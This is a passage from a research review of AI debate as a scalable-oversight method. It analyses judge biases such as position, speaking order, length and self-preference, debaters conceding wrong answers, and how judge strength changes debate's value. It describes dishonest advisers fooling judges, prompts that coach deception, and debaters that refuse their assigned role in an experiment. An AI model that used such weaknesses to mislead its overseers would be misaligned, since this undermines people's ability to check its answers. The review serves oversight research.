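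But neither remedy restores the accuracy that the judge loses by ignoring the arguments. With a random order, a judge that defaults on a share *d* of questions and has accuracy *a* on the rest loses

*d* × (*a* − ½)

In the example, that is 4 points. If judges rely on position more in debate, they also lose more accuracy there, which could mask a small gain from debate. This may have contributed to the DeepMind study's null result on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge.

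A stricter remedy is to keep only the verdicts that stay the same when the order is swapped. The judge in the example would then keep its verdicts on only 80% of the questions and be right on 70% of those. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested position swapping on LLMBar, a benchmark where one response is clearly better, and every model's score fell by 4 to 13 points because the procedure discarded correct verdicts. Counting the discarded questions as failures would lower the example judge's score from 66% to 56%.

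### Position bias in current models

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) audited 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. It measured how far the share of verdicts for one position was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. If these judges followed the pattern in the worked example, Gemini would default to one position on less than 1% of questions and Qwen on about 38%. A judge that defaults on 38% of questions and is 70% accurate on the rest loses almost 8 percentage points of accuracy. Frontier and reasoning models had less position bias than small, cheap ones, but still had some.

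A low average position bias can hide unstable verdicts, because a judge's preference for the first answer on some questions cancels out its preference for the second on others. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted both preferences in comparisons of text summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 comparisons and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose whichever came second in 68 and whichever came first in 38.

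*LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight models compare chatbot responses containing advertisements. On average, 31% of their verdicts changed when the responses swapped places, and even the most stable model changed 24% of its verdicts. Some of these changes may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

The size of the bias also depends on the material. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none on MT-Bench, but *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which evaluates spoken conversations, found that the model favoured the response listed first by 4.7 points. Long texts may be especially difficult to judge consistently. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, gave conflicting verdicts on 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset when the order was swapped. Debate transcripts are long, but none of these five studies used debates, so researchers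 need to measure the bias on their own transcripts.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four judge models, and the classifiers could predict which verdicts would change after swapping the order. Debate researchers with access to a judge's internals could use such a classifier to find the least stable verdicts, and may not have to judge everything twice.

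### The advantage of speaking second

In Khan and colleagues' debates, both sides wrote their arguments simultaneously. In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first one's latest argument before replying and also has the last word.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats. Four models debated each other on 145 questions with no agreed answer, many of them moral dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates. If order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of these, and more than 162 only about once in 40 tries. The second debater won far more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings, all except OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

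Part of this advantage may come from how the debaters got their sides. The first debater chose a side, and the second took the other. Before the choice, the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with the model's own beliefs, and models often picked the side that this judge would like. But the real judge was told to be objective and did not play that character. The second debater may therefore often have received the side that the models, and probably the judge, already found more convincing. The judge did have strong preferences. On average, it chose the same side in 86% of the sequential debates on a question, whichever models were arguing.

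Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates, but speaking order could still have biased their judges. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the debater with the correct answer speaks second, and 60% when that debater speaks first. If the order is random, the judge is right 70% of the time overall, which could be the same as its accuracy in simultaneous debates. To detect the bias, researchers have to report accuracy separately for each order.

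Carro and colleagues (2026) chose simultaneous debates to avoid favouring the second speaker. Neither debater gets an extra chance to reply, but the judge still reads one argument before the other, so position bias remains.

A more capable judge can be more sensitive to speaking order. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on claims about Covid and the climate. Speaking order affected GPT-4o's verdicts more than those of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model.

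Speaking first can help in other formats. *When Order Matters* (2026) studied groups of three models that discuss a question in turn and settle it by majority. A strong model's influence on the final answer was 21 percentage points greater when it spoke first than when it spoke last. This is weak evidence about debates before a judge, because debaters with assigned sides can't adopt an earlier speaker's answer as later speakers in these groups can.

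The best-known result on speaking order with human judges is also hard to interpret. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. The judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second (p < 0.001).

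However, the study used only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Some stories were much harder than others. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% to 72%. Those differences alone would produce an accuracy gap of about 8, 14 or 29 points between the two pairs of stories, depending on how the stories are paired. The reported p-value is calculated as if each judge provided independent evidence about order, but the comparison is in effect between two pairs of stories. Using both speaking orders for each story would fix this.

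### Longer arguments

Khan and colleagues noticed verbosity bias while trying to improve their debaters. Debaters that revised their arguments after criticism won more often, but their arguments also got much longer. To measure the effect of length, the researchers ran a tournament on 291 questions with six debaters: Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo, each told to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, Elo ratings rose with length.

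The researchers attribute this to a bias towards longer arguments, even when they are worse. The tournament alone can't establish that, because longer arguments have room for more quotations, and quotations helped the judge most on QuALITY. A cleaner test would be to pad the arguments without adding evidence.

The evidence from human judges has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues made one side of some debates wordier, which shifted verdicts towards that side by 11.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 22. But the wordier side also got an extra supporting reason, and the researchers kept a wordier version only if it moved at least one of six screening models towards the wordier side and none away from it. The effect in ordinary debates may therefore be smaller. People do seem to share the preference to some extent. In *MTalk-Bench*, they favoured longer responses by 12.9%,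 compared with 17.3% for model judges.

When two copies of the same model debate, they tend to write about the same amount, so length bias largely cancels out. It is a bigger problem when researchers compare different debaters or compare debate with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues asked debaters and consultants for at most 150 words per turn. Over three rounds, a judge could read 900 words of argument in a debate but only 450 from a consultant. Some of debate's lead over consultancy in that study may therefore come from the extra text.

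Khan and colleagues avoided this by giving advisers twice as many words. They first tried this with human judges in a 16-question pilot, and debate still beat consultancy. In another pilot, people judged debates with arguments of either 80 to 110 words or 300 to 350 words. Their accuracy was similar to that in the other experiments with GPT-4 models, so tripling the length for both sides made little difference.

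Word limits are hard to enforce. Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than the prompt requested, so Khan and colleagues asked for 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150. One debater could still write twice as much as the other.

Shorter arguments may also help because models seem to judge them better. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) had models rank arguments from online debates, then compared the rankings with a formal calculation of each argument's strength. With basic instructions, the correlation was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments, 0.11 for the third quarter and 0.24 for the longest. In 2026, Carro and colleagues limited turns to 100 words to keep human judges' attention.

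But a tight length limit can also hide an advantage for debate if the correct answer takes longer to explain than the wrong one, as it might in mathematics. It also doesn't stop formatting from swaying judges. In *Judging the Judges*, four of the five models preferred text with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, more often than people did, and style was the largest bias the study measured. Debate researchers could remove this bias by converting all arguments to plain text.

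### Judges and related models

Self-preference is difficult to measure because a judge that chooses its own text may be right to do so. It may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard and it repeats the mistake it made when answering. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes measuring self-preference as the difference between how often a judge favours its own wrong answers and how often it favours wrong answers from another model of similar ability. The bias may extend beyond a judge's own text, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that merely behaved like them.

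When copies of one model debate each other, both sides should sound equally familiar to the judge, so self-preference can't explain why debate beat direct answering in the main 2024 experiments. It could still make consultancy look worse if a familiar style makes the judge trust the adviser more, since dishonest advisers start with less trust and can gain more.

Tournaments between different models give conflicting evidence on whether judges favor debaters built on their own model or model family. Khan and colleagues found that changing the judge altered the ranking of some of the 20 debaters, but saw "no clear sign" that judges ranked debaters built on their own model higher. Kenton and colleagues found that two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and speculated that the judges preferred models from their own family.

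Khan and colleagues had the better design for detecting a judge's preference for its own model family. GPT and Claude models judged the same matches between GPT and Claude debaters, so such a preference should have appeared as disagreement between the judges. But they report no formal test for it, and GPT-4 Turbo had selected the arguments that every judge read.

The two judges and four of the five debaters in the DeepMind tournament were Google models. The fifth debater, GPT-3.5, may have scored badly because of judge bias against its style, weak arguments, or chance, since the tournament was small. Google's Gemma 7B did relatively better when the weaker Gemini model judged. That is consistent with a bias toward models from the same family, but a weaker judge may also be easier for a weak debater to persuade. Testing a judge from outside Google on the same transcripts would help separate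 these explanations.

A judge from a third model family removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it may still write more like one debater than the other. A panel of judges from several families can outvote one member's preference, but not a preference that most members share. Panel members can also disagree often. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a panel judged 60 debates between different models and was unanimous in only 38.3% of them. The paper reported poor reliability between judges and based its main conclusions on other evidence.

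### Using all the remedies together

In *Arguing for the Truth?*, a small project, Mester combined three remedies for judge bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 50 questions twice, swapping roles the second time. Every statement had a word limit, and the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, came from a different model family than either debater.

The judge still gave some verdicts that made no sense. In six debates on yes-or-no questions, it chose "True" as the correct answer but declared the debater arguing for "False" the winner. In a debate about contract law, it invented a third answer that combined parts of the other two. Mester counted these debates by the winner the judge had declared, so the accuracy figures depend partly on that choice.

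The role exchange was meant to have each model argue for both answers, which makes the comparison between Claude and Gemini fairer, but it did not also balance the position of the answers. If the models swap both places and answers, each answer stays in the same position, so a judge that favours the first debater favours the same answer both times. To balance position as well, researchers have to vary the order of the answers separately from the models that defend them.

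## Debaters that argue weakly for the wrong answer, and prompts that change how often

A judge sometimes reaches the right answer because the debater defending the wrong one concedes. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and advisers often conceded when they had to defend a false answer, despite instructions not to. A concession raises measured accuracy, but it doesn't show that the judge could see through a debater that argued hard for the wrong answer. How often debaters concede depends on the task, the model and small details of the prompt.

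### Why models give in

Khan and colleagues attribute weak arguments for the wrong answer to the models' training. Human feedback tends to reward honest answers, but a debate prompt may ask for a convincing case for something the model can tell is false. Some models then say outright that their assigned answer is wrong. Others write a solution that leads to the assigned answer, then point out the error they had to introduce.

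Concessions were rarer on QuALITY than on exam questions such as those in MMLU. A long story contains lines that seem to support either answer, but a wrong answer in physics or algebra may have no evidence to support it. Rewriting the prompts did not stop the concessions on exam questions. The researchers expected better results from models trained only to be helpful.

In Mester's small project, models debated MMLU questions in roles such as expert physicist. In algebra, mathematics and physics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro repeatedly dropped their assigned answers partway through the debate. Some debaters suggested working with their opponent to find the right answer, and one objected that "it would be unethical to argue for an incorrect answer". Claude wrote a note to the human evaluator explaining that it understood its instructions but, as a mathematician, had to admit a definite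 error.

Mester suspected that the expert roles encouraged this behaviour. But the law and philosophy questions also had tailored roles, and the most notable cases were all in mathematics and physics, where a mistake is easier to prove. The judge's accuracy was low despite the concessions. In several debates both sides changed their answers, sometimes to answers that were not among the options, so a concession did not always indicate the correct answer.

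### What concessions do to the score

Suppose the debater with the wrong answer concedes in 30% of debates, and the judge always picks the other side when that happens. In the other 70%, the judge is right 60% of the time. Measured accuracy is

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%

The judge's accuracy with debate is 72%, and 12 of those points come from debaters giving up. If the judge scores 65% by answering directly, debate seems to add 7 points, but the judge scored only 60% when both debaters argued seriously.

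However, comparing that 60% with the 65% would be unfair, because debaters probably concede most often on questions where the truth is easiest to see, and the judge would do well on those without a debate. If the judge, answering directly, gets 80% of the conceded questions right, it must get about 59% of the others right to average 65%, so the contested debates would have made almost no difference. Researchers who leave out conceded debates need to leave the same questions out of the baseline.

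Concessions also raise scores in consultancy. A judge who believes the adviser 80% of the time, whichever answer it defends, scores 50%. If the adviser concedes in 30% of the sessions in which it has the wrong answer, the score rises to 62%. In these examples, concessions add 12 points to both debate and consultancy but nothing to direct answering. They may therefore inflate debate's lead over direct answering while having little effect on its lead over consultancy.

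Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that honesty training may have hampered the dishonest side in their experiments. The truth was easier for their debaters to argue for, particularly on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate still had no consistent advantage over direct answering on those tasks. If some debaters were arguing weakly for wrong answers, debaters that argued harder for them would have made debate look worse.

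Concessions may not explain most of debate's gain on QuALITY. Best-of-N selection should discard most drafts that concede, because they are unpersuasive. If debate worked mainly because the wrong side conceded, choosing from more drafts should have made judges less accurate, but Khan and colleagues found that it made them more accurate.

Khan and colleagues argue that concessions are a problem even though the model is telling the truth. If a model conceded every time it had to argue for the wrong answer, the judge would be 100% accurate, but the method would be useless on questions where the model doesn't know the answer either. It would also offer no protection against a model that is willing to deceive. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* lists as a limitation that its own debates assume both debaters will really compete.

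### Small changes to the prompt

When Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of the adviser's prompt, the adviser conceded on an extra 3% of questions. Even if every new concession corrected a wrong verdict, average accuracy would rise by only 1.5 points, because each question had one session with an honest adviser and one with a dishonest adviser. But several such changes could add up to a few points, which is as large as many of the differences between debate and direct answering outside QuALITY.

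Concessions became more common when a second model criticized a debater's draft and the debater revised it. The critic sometimes asked for evidence that the story didn't contain, and a debater with the wrong answer then conceded. The researchers reduced concessions by repeating the assigned answer in the request for a revision, telling the debater not to concede, and letting it ignore criticism that would weaken its case. They also told the critic to help build an argument without quotations if the story had none that helped.

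Debaters with the wrong answer were also more likely to mention the critique in their arguments. This could have shown the judge which side was lying, so the researchers rejected arguments that contained the word "critique".

A prompt that works for one model may not work for another. The team first tested its prompts on Claude 2, and some of the improvements disappeared with GPT-4 Turbo. For example, they added a message in which the model appeared to confirm which answer it was defending. Claude 2.1 then conceded less and won more often, but the message had less effect on GPT-4 Turbo. The team eventually tuned the prompts on both models together. The DeepMind study based its prompts on these, but its Gemini debaters may have conceded at a different rate from those two models.

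Khan and colleagues chose prompts by how often a debater won, averaged over both sides, rather than by judge accuracy, to avoid rewarding concessions. When a debater assigned the wrong answer concedes, its win rate falls but the judge's accuracy rises. Tuning prompts for accuracy may therefore produce debaters that concede more readily.

### Why both sides get the same instructions

Khan and colleagues also tried giving the debater with the wrong answer its own prompt, with tips on how to deceive. Judge accuracy went up, but the researchers found that these debaters were often admitting that they had the wrong answer.

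They recommend identical prompts for both debaters for four reasons. Telling a model that its answer is wrong, or that it should deceive, makes it more likely to give up. Different prompts can also produce subtle differences in behaviour that let the judge work out which side is which. If the debaters are copies of one model that learns by competing against itself, they should get the same instructions. In real use, nobody knows which answer is wrong, so nobody could decide which debater should get the deceptive prompt.

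Identical prompts don't guarantee equal effort, because a model can often work out that its answer is false. Carro and colleagues (2026) worried about a less obvious kind of concession, in which two truthful debaters drift towards the same position and differ only in wording, so they required each side to argue in line with a broader claim. On a question about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the debater with the false answer, that the policy supported exploratory research, had to stay consistent with the claim that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

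This rule keeps the two sides' positions distinct, but it may also make the wrong side easier to beat, since a broad false claim is often easier to refute than a narrow one. In the 2018 digit experiment, the honest debater won more often when the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start.

### When the honest side argues badly

Debaters with the correct answer can also argue badly. In the main human trial by Khan and colleagues, judges chose the wrong answer in 161 of 953 sessions. The researchers labelled the causes of each mistake and often found several. Their percentages are consistent with 57 of the mistakes coming from debates and 104 from consultancies.

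| What contributed to the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater or adviser used evidence poorly | 67% | 13% |
| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent properly | 26% | – |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotations | 26% | 5% |
| Judge misread the arguments or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| Correct answer required large inferences from the text | 14% | 4% |
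| Debate or consultancy was confusing | 9% | 1% |
| Judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 5% | 3% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | – | 74% |
| Judge trusted a dishonest adviser without plausible evidence | – | 14% |

Besides choosing the wrong quotations, honest debaters often repeated old ones instead of finding new evidence. If judges had chosen the right answer in all of the roughly 38 debates with poorly used evidence, they would have been right about 96% of the time instead of 88%.

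Over all their debates, the models were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer. These figures don't show otherwise, because they cover only sessions the judge got wrong, and the judge usually gets the answer right when a dishonest debater argues badly. The table does show that weak debating can lower measured accuracy as well as raise it.

Researchers can pay human debaters to put more effort into the harder side. In their two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues paid writers for each judge who chose the answer they defended, $0.20 if it was correct and $0.75 if it was wrong. They reasoned that arguments for a correct answer are harder to rebut. Writers defending a wrong answer also got $0.75 if the judge abstained. A writer who persuaded about 27% of judges to choose a wrong answer therefore earned as much as one who persuaded every judge to choose a correct one.

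Even so, when the researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, those for the correct answer scored higher. This suggests that the truth is easier to defend even when writers arguing against it have a good reason to try. The bonus does not prove that writers tried equally hard on both sides, though, and it could have led them to neglect the questions on which they had the correct answer.

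### Do models argue better for what they believe?

A model may believe a wrong answer, and then it has no reason to argue weakly for it. Experiments that record only which answer is correct can't show whether a model believes the wrong answer it defends. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro and her co-authors measured beliefs before the debates. They asked the four models 300 contested questions, five times each, and took each model's most common response as its belief. They then dropped every question on which any model's answer changed after rewording, which left the 145 used in the debates.

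All four models had higher persuasiveness ratings and won more often as lone advisers when they argued for the answer they believed.

However, when GPT-5-chat compared a model's arguments for and against its own belief on the same question, it rated those against the belief as clearer and more relevant. They also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more, which one wouldn't expect from a debater that was holding back. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more mental effort, at least in people, and so produces more elaborate arguments.

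The judge's own opinions could explain why the models nevertheless won more often when defending their beliefs. In the simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, about as consistently as in the sequential ones. A debater that shared the judge's view on 80% of questions would therefore win about 71% of the time when defending its own beliefs and 29% when opposing them, even if it argued equally well in both cases. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role, and describe their method of measuring the debaters' beliefs as relatively weak. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that models argue weakly when they oppose their own beliefs.

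A better test would use debaters that try equally hard on both sides. This would remove the advantage that correct answers get from debaters' reluctance to lie, and show how much advantage remains. Some advantage must remain for debate to work, because if a model debating a copy of itself won as often with wrong answers as with correct ones, the judge would be right only half the time.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained or selected debaters to argue well for wrong answers. In 2024, Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on winning arguments from the human debates at New York University, but it couldn't produce compelling debates. The training data may also have offered little practice in lying, because human judges had been right in 84% of those debates, so most of the winning arguments were for correct answers.

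In the closest recent work, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions. If six of eight judge votes accept a solution, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The critic therefore has a reason to attack even a correct solution, much as the human writers had a reason to defend a wrong answer. But the solver never has to defend an assigned answer.

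The researchers prompted the critic either to confirm correct solutions and criticize only material flaws, or to give the strongest evidence against the solution. The first prompt conflicts with the reward whenever the solution is correct, because the critic gets no reward for persuading the judge to accept it.

### Letting a debater choose its side

Another response to reluctant debaters is to let a model choose which answer to defend. In the 2024 DeepMind study, Kenton and colleagues examined open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it would have given anyway. They also introduced open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, chooses its answer and its opponent must argue for the other.

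The researchers reused existing debates. They asked the debater model each question directly, then labelled the side of each debate that matched its answer as the protagonist. For open consultancy, they kept only the sessions in which the adviser happened to be assigned the answer it preferred. Relabelling the debates shows how accurate the judge is when the model's own answer is right and when it is wrong. It can't change the judge's overall accuracy, because every debate has one protagonist.

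The model preferred the correct answer on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the image questions. In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right or wrong answer, so they were very accurate when it was right and did badly when it was wrong. In open debate, they were somewhat less accurate when the protagonist had chosen the right answer but much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one.

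Whether debate or open consultancy has the higher average accuracy depends on how often the model chooses the right answer. If it does so 84% of the time, debate has to gain more than 5 points on the wrong choices for every point it loses on the right ones. At 71%, about 2.5 points are enough. On the hidden-text tasks, open consultancy had the higher average accuracy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

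Kenton and colleagues still see an advantage for debate, because oversight is meant to catch the stronger model's mistakes. If a judge approves whatever the adviser chooses, training on the judge's verdicts will reinforce the adviser's mistakes. Open debate makes that less likely, but it also leads judges to reject some correct answers.

The open-role data also provide a rough check on reluctant lying. Judges were less accurate when an adviser defended a wrong answer that it preferred than when advisers defended wrong answers in general. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because the questions the model gets wrong are harder than average. An adviser may also argue more convincingly when it doesn't know that its answer is wrong. One way to separate these explanations would be to compare questions that the judge finds equally difficult without help.

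Open consultancy avoids assigning a model to argue for an answer it would have rejected, because the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Open debate avoids this only for the protagonist. The opponent must defend the other answer, which the same model would have rejected. That answer is usually wrong, since the protagonist is right most of the time, but it is sometimes correct.

A real choice of sides would also let a model pick the answer the judge wants to hear, as models often did in the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues. The models rarely abandoned their own beliefs when they had no description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often as lone advisers than in debates, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates. Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem by inferring each choice from the model's direct answer.

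Kenton and colleagues propose a fully open version in which both debaters choose their answers and may pick the same one, much as the original 2018 proposal allowed. Elasky and colleagues similarly let a critic agree or disagree. No debater would then have to argue for something it thinks is false. But two copies of one model will usually choose the same answer, even when it is wrong, and the judge would then hear no objection.

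## Whether debate's advantage shrinks as judges get stronger

How much debate helps depends on the judge as well as the debaters. Two of the main studies found different effects of judge strength. Khan and colleagues found that stronger judges gained more from debate when they couldn't see the story. Kenton and colleagues found that the strongest judge, when it could see everything, did worse with a debate than alone. These results are compatible because a stronger model can answer more exam questions by itself but can't know a story it hasn't read.

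### The results judge by judge

Khan and colleagues gave several model judges the same transcripts of debates on 400 QuALITY questions, with GPT-4 Turbo arguing both sides. Stronger models were more accurate after a debate and recovered a larger share of the performance gap, the difference in accuracy between judging alone and judging with the story. In consultancy, stronger models were barely more accurate than weaker ones and recovered a smaller share of the gap.

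A judge can recover a smaller share of the gap between its accuracy alone and its accuracy with the story, even if it does no worse after consultancy. Suppose two judges both score 50% alone and 54% after consultancy, but the weaker one scores 75% with the story and the stronger one 92%. The stronger judge has recovered 4 of 42 points (about 10%) and the weaker one 4 of 25 (16%), only because the stronger judge reads the story better.

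The researchers also tried to improve GPT-4 Turbo as a judge by having it judge each transcript several times and taking the majority verdict. This raised accuracy by 4 points after debates but lowered it by up to half a point after consultancies. They saw this as further evidence that consultancy gets worse as judges improve.

But voting makes a judge more consistent without changing its ability. A judge that is right 90% of the time with an honest adviser and 20% of the time with a dishonest one averages 55%. With a majority vote of three independent judgments, it is right 97% and 10% of the time, and the average falls to 54%. It falls because the dishonest adviser now fools the judge 90% of the time instead of 80%, which outweighs the gain with the honest adviser.

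Pooling the verdicts of several people raised accuracy in every protocol. In debate, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Individuals were wrong in only 22% of consultancies. Even if dishonest advisers had caused all of those errors, they would have fooled people less than half the time, so the majority verdict would usually have been correct.

Kenton and colleagues kept Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and changed the judge.

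| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, hidden text | Debate compared with direct answering, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

The researchers gave little weight to the top and bottom rows when nothing was hidden from the judge. They thought Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters, so its result is weak evidence about supervising a stronger model. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were the most relevant judges, and they gained little or nothing from debate.

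These two models judged about equally well, and p-values of 0.037 and 0.1 are not far apart, so the results don't show that debate helps one and not the other. The apparent pattern of a gain in the middle and losses at both ends depends on one borderline result.

Gemma 7B's failure on the hidden-text tasks is more informative. It scored higher when it could read the article, so it could find answers in a text, but it couldn't do the same with a debate, where one side always argues for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues similarly found that trivial features of one side's argument could mislead weak judges. In their experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo became significantly less accurate when debates ran beyond two rounds, and they advised other researchers to use a judge at least as capable as GPT-4 Turbo.

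### What a debate adds and what it takes away

A debate can correct a judge's mistake, but it can also talk the judge out of a right answer. Suppose a judge answering alone is right on a share *a* of the questions. The debate corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Accuracy then changes by

*c*(1 − *a*) − *sa*

The judge gains only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *s*). Some invented numbers show how judges of different strength could fare.

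| Judge | Accuracy alone | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't follow the arguments | 60% | 30% | 30% | 54% |
| Can follow them and needs help | 65% | 40% | 10% | 72.5% |
| Can follow them but rarely needs help | 85% | 40% | 10% | 82.5% |
| Can follow them but can't see the story | 50% | 40% | 10% | 65% |

A judge that can't follow the arguments is as likely to change a correct answer as a wrong one. Since most of its initial answers are correct, it loses more correct answers than it gains.

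The other three judges weigh arguments equally well, and they all have a break-even point of 80%. The judge that scores 85% alone makes few mistakes for debate to correct and has many right answers that debate could overturn. Even if debate never misled this judge, its score could rise by at most 15 points. This limit, called the ceiling effect, applies to any kind of help.

On QuALITY, the judge can't see the story, so even a very capable judge scores far below the ceiling without the debate, and its ability mainly affects how well it uses the debate. Stronger judges can therefore gain more from debate on QuALITY and less on exam questions.

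A capable judge may also solve the problem without using the debate, as Khan and colleagues suggested. In that case *c* and *s* would both be close to zero, and debate would make no difference. Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with debate, so the arguments must have affected at least some of its answers.

These numbers show that the explanation can produce the observed pattern, but not that the explanation is correct. A direct check would compare each judge's answers with and without the debate, and count how many changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Two judges with the same net change can have very different counts, because one may be ignoring the debaters while the other follows them to both right and wrong answers.

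### When the two measures disagree

Whether the advantage shrinks can depend on how researchers measure it. Suppose a perfectly informed judge would score 100%.

| | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 50% | 80% |
| Debate | 70% | 92% |
| Gain in percentage points | 20 | 12 |
| Performance gap recovered | 40% | 60% |

The stronger judge gained fewer percentage points, but debate removed 60% of its errors, compared with 40% of the weaker judge's. Percentage points measure how many more questions in this set the judge gets right, while performance gap recovered measures how well debate works on the questions where the judge could still improve.

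The 2024 QuALITY results are a milder example. Debate added about 28 points of accuracy for both human judges and GPT-4 Turbo, but it closed 70% of the gap between baseline accuracy and 100% for the humans and only 53% for the model.

Performance gap recovered becomes unreliable when the gap is small. If a judge scores 90% alone and 95% when fully informed, a score of 92% after debate means debate recovered 40% of the gap. On 400 questions, that 92% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the share recovered could be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than 90%. Including the uncertainty in the other two scores would widen that range.

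As judges improve, debate has less room to raise their scores on a given benchmark, but people would mainly use debate on questions the judge can't answer alone. A fairer comparison would give each judge questions it answers correctly, say, 60% of the time without debate. The stronger judge would then get harder questions, and the debaters would need to be able to answer them, which GPT-4 couldn't do on GPQA.

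### Thirteen models as judges and debaters

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* tested far more judges than either 2024 study. It used thirteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to ChatGPT-4o, and paired every judge with every debater. The debates covered 20 questions from each of four datasets: TruthfulQA, PrOntoQA, QuALITY and BoolQ. Each debate lasted three rounds, and the judge couldn't see the source texts for QuALITY and BoolQ.

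The researchers gave each model separate ratings as a judge and as a debater, based on the same Elo formula that Khan and colleagues used. But here the judge plays against the debaters. The judge wins if it chooses the correct answer, and the debaters win if it chooses the wrong one, even though one of them argued for the correct answer. The researchers plotted both ratings against a rough measure of general ability, the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

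On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges, but debater ratings stayed flat. QuALITY and PrOntoQA gave similar results, while on BoolQ both ratings were mostly flat. The researchers found this promising because it suggests a good judge might cope even with extremely persuasive debaters.

They expected the debaters' ratings to stay flat because debate is adversarial, so improving the debater model strengthens both sides. But this result doesn't match the trend in the 2024 QuALITY tournament. If more capable debaters had made the truth clearer, wrong verdicts would have become rarer and the debaters' ratings would have fallen. Twenty questions per dataset are too few to settle this disagreement, and testing more models doesn't make up for that because every judge faced the same 20.

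The rising line for judges doesn't show that stronger judges gain more from debate either. The ratings measure accuracy after a debate, and a stronger model would probably also answer more TruthfulQA questions correctly alone. Measuring the gain would require comparing each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering directly.

The researchers then used the fitted lines to estimate how well oversight would work when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. They considered a chain in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and they chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of success. For debate, that chance was an estimated 51.7% at a total gap of 400 Arena points, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

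Their three other oversight games, including one in which a model had to find hidden malicious behaviour in computer code, had estimated success rates of 9.4% to 13.5% at the same gap. Debate looks much safer at an estimated 51.7%, but a judge that picks a side at random succeeds half the time. The researchers point out that random players almost never win the other games. The judge would therefore get almost nothing from the debate.

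The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the thirteen models spanned only 274 Arena points and no pair was 400 points apart. It assumes that the ratings continue along the fitted lines. But the researchers' own theory allows for plateaus, with a minimum ability below which a model can't play the game usefully and a maximum above which more ability doesn't help. Gemma 7B may have been below the minimum in the DeepMind study.

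### Judges compared in 2026

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a cooperative protocol in which two models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers. The two models first answered difficult exam questions independently. The researchers kept only the questions that exactly one model answered correctly, and they hid nothing from the judge.

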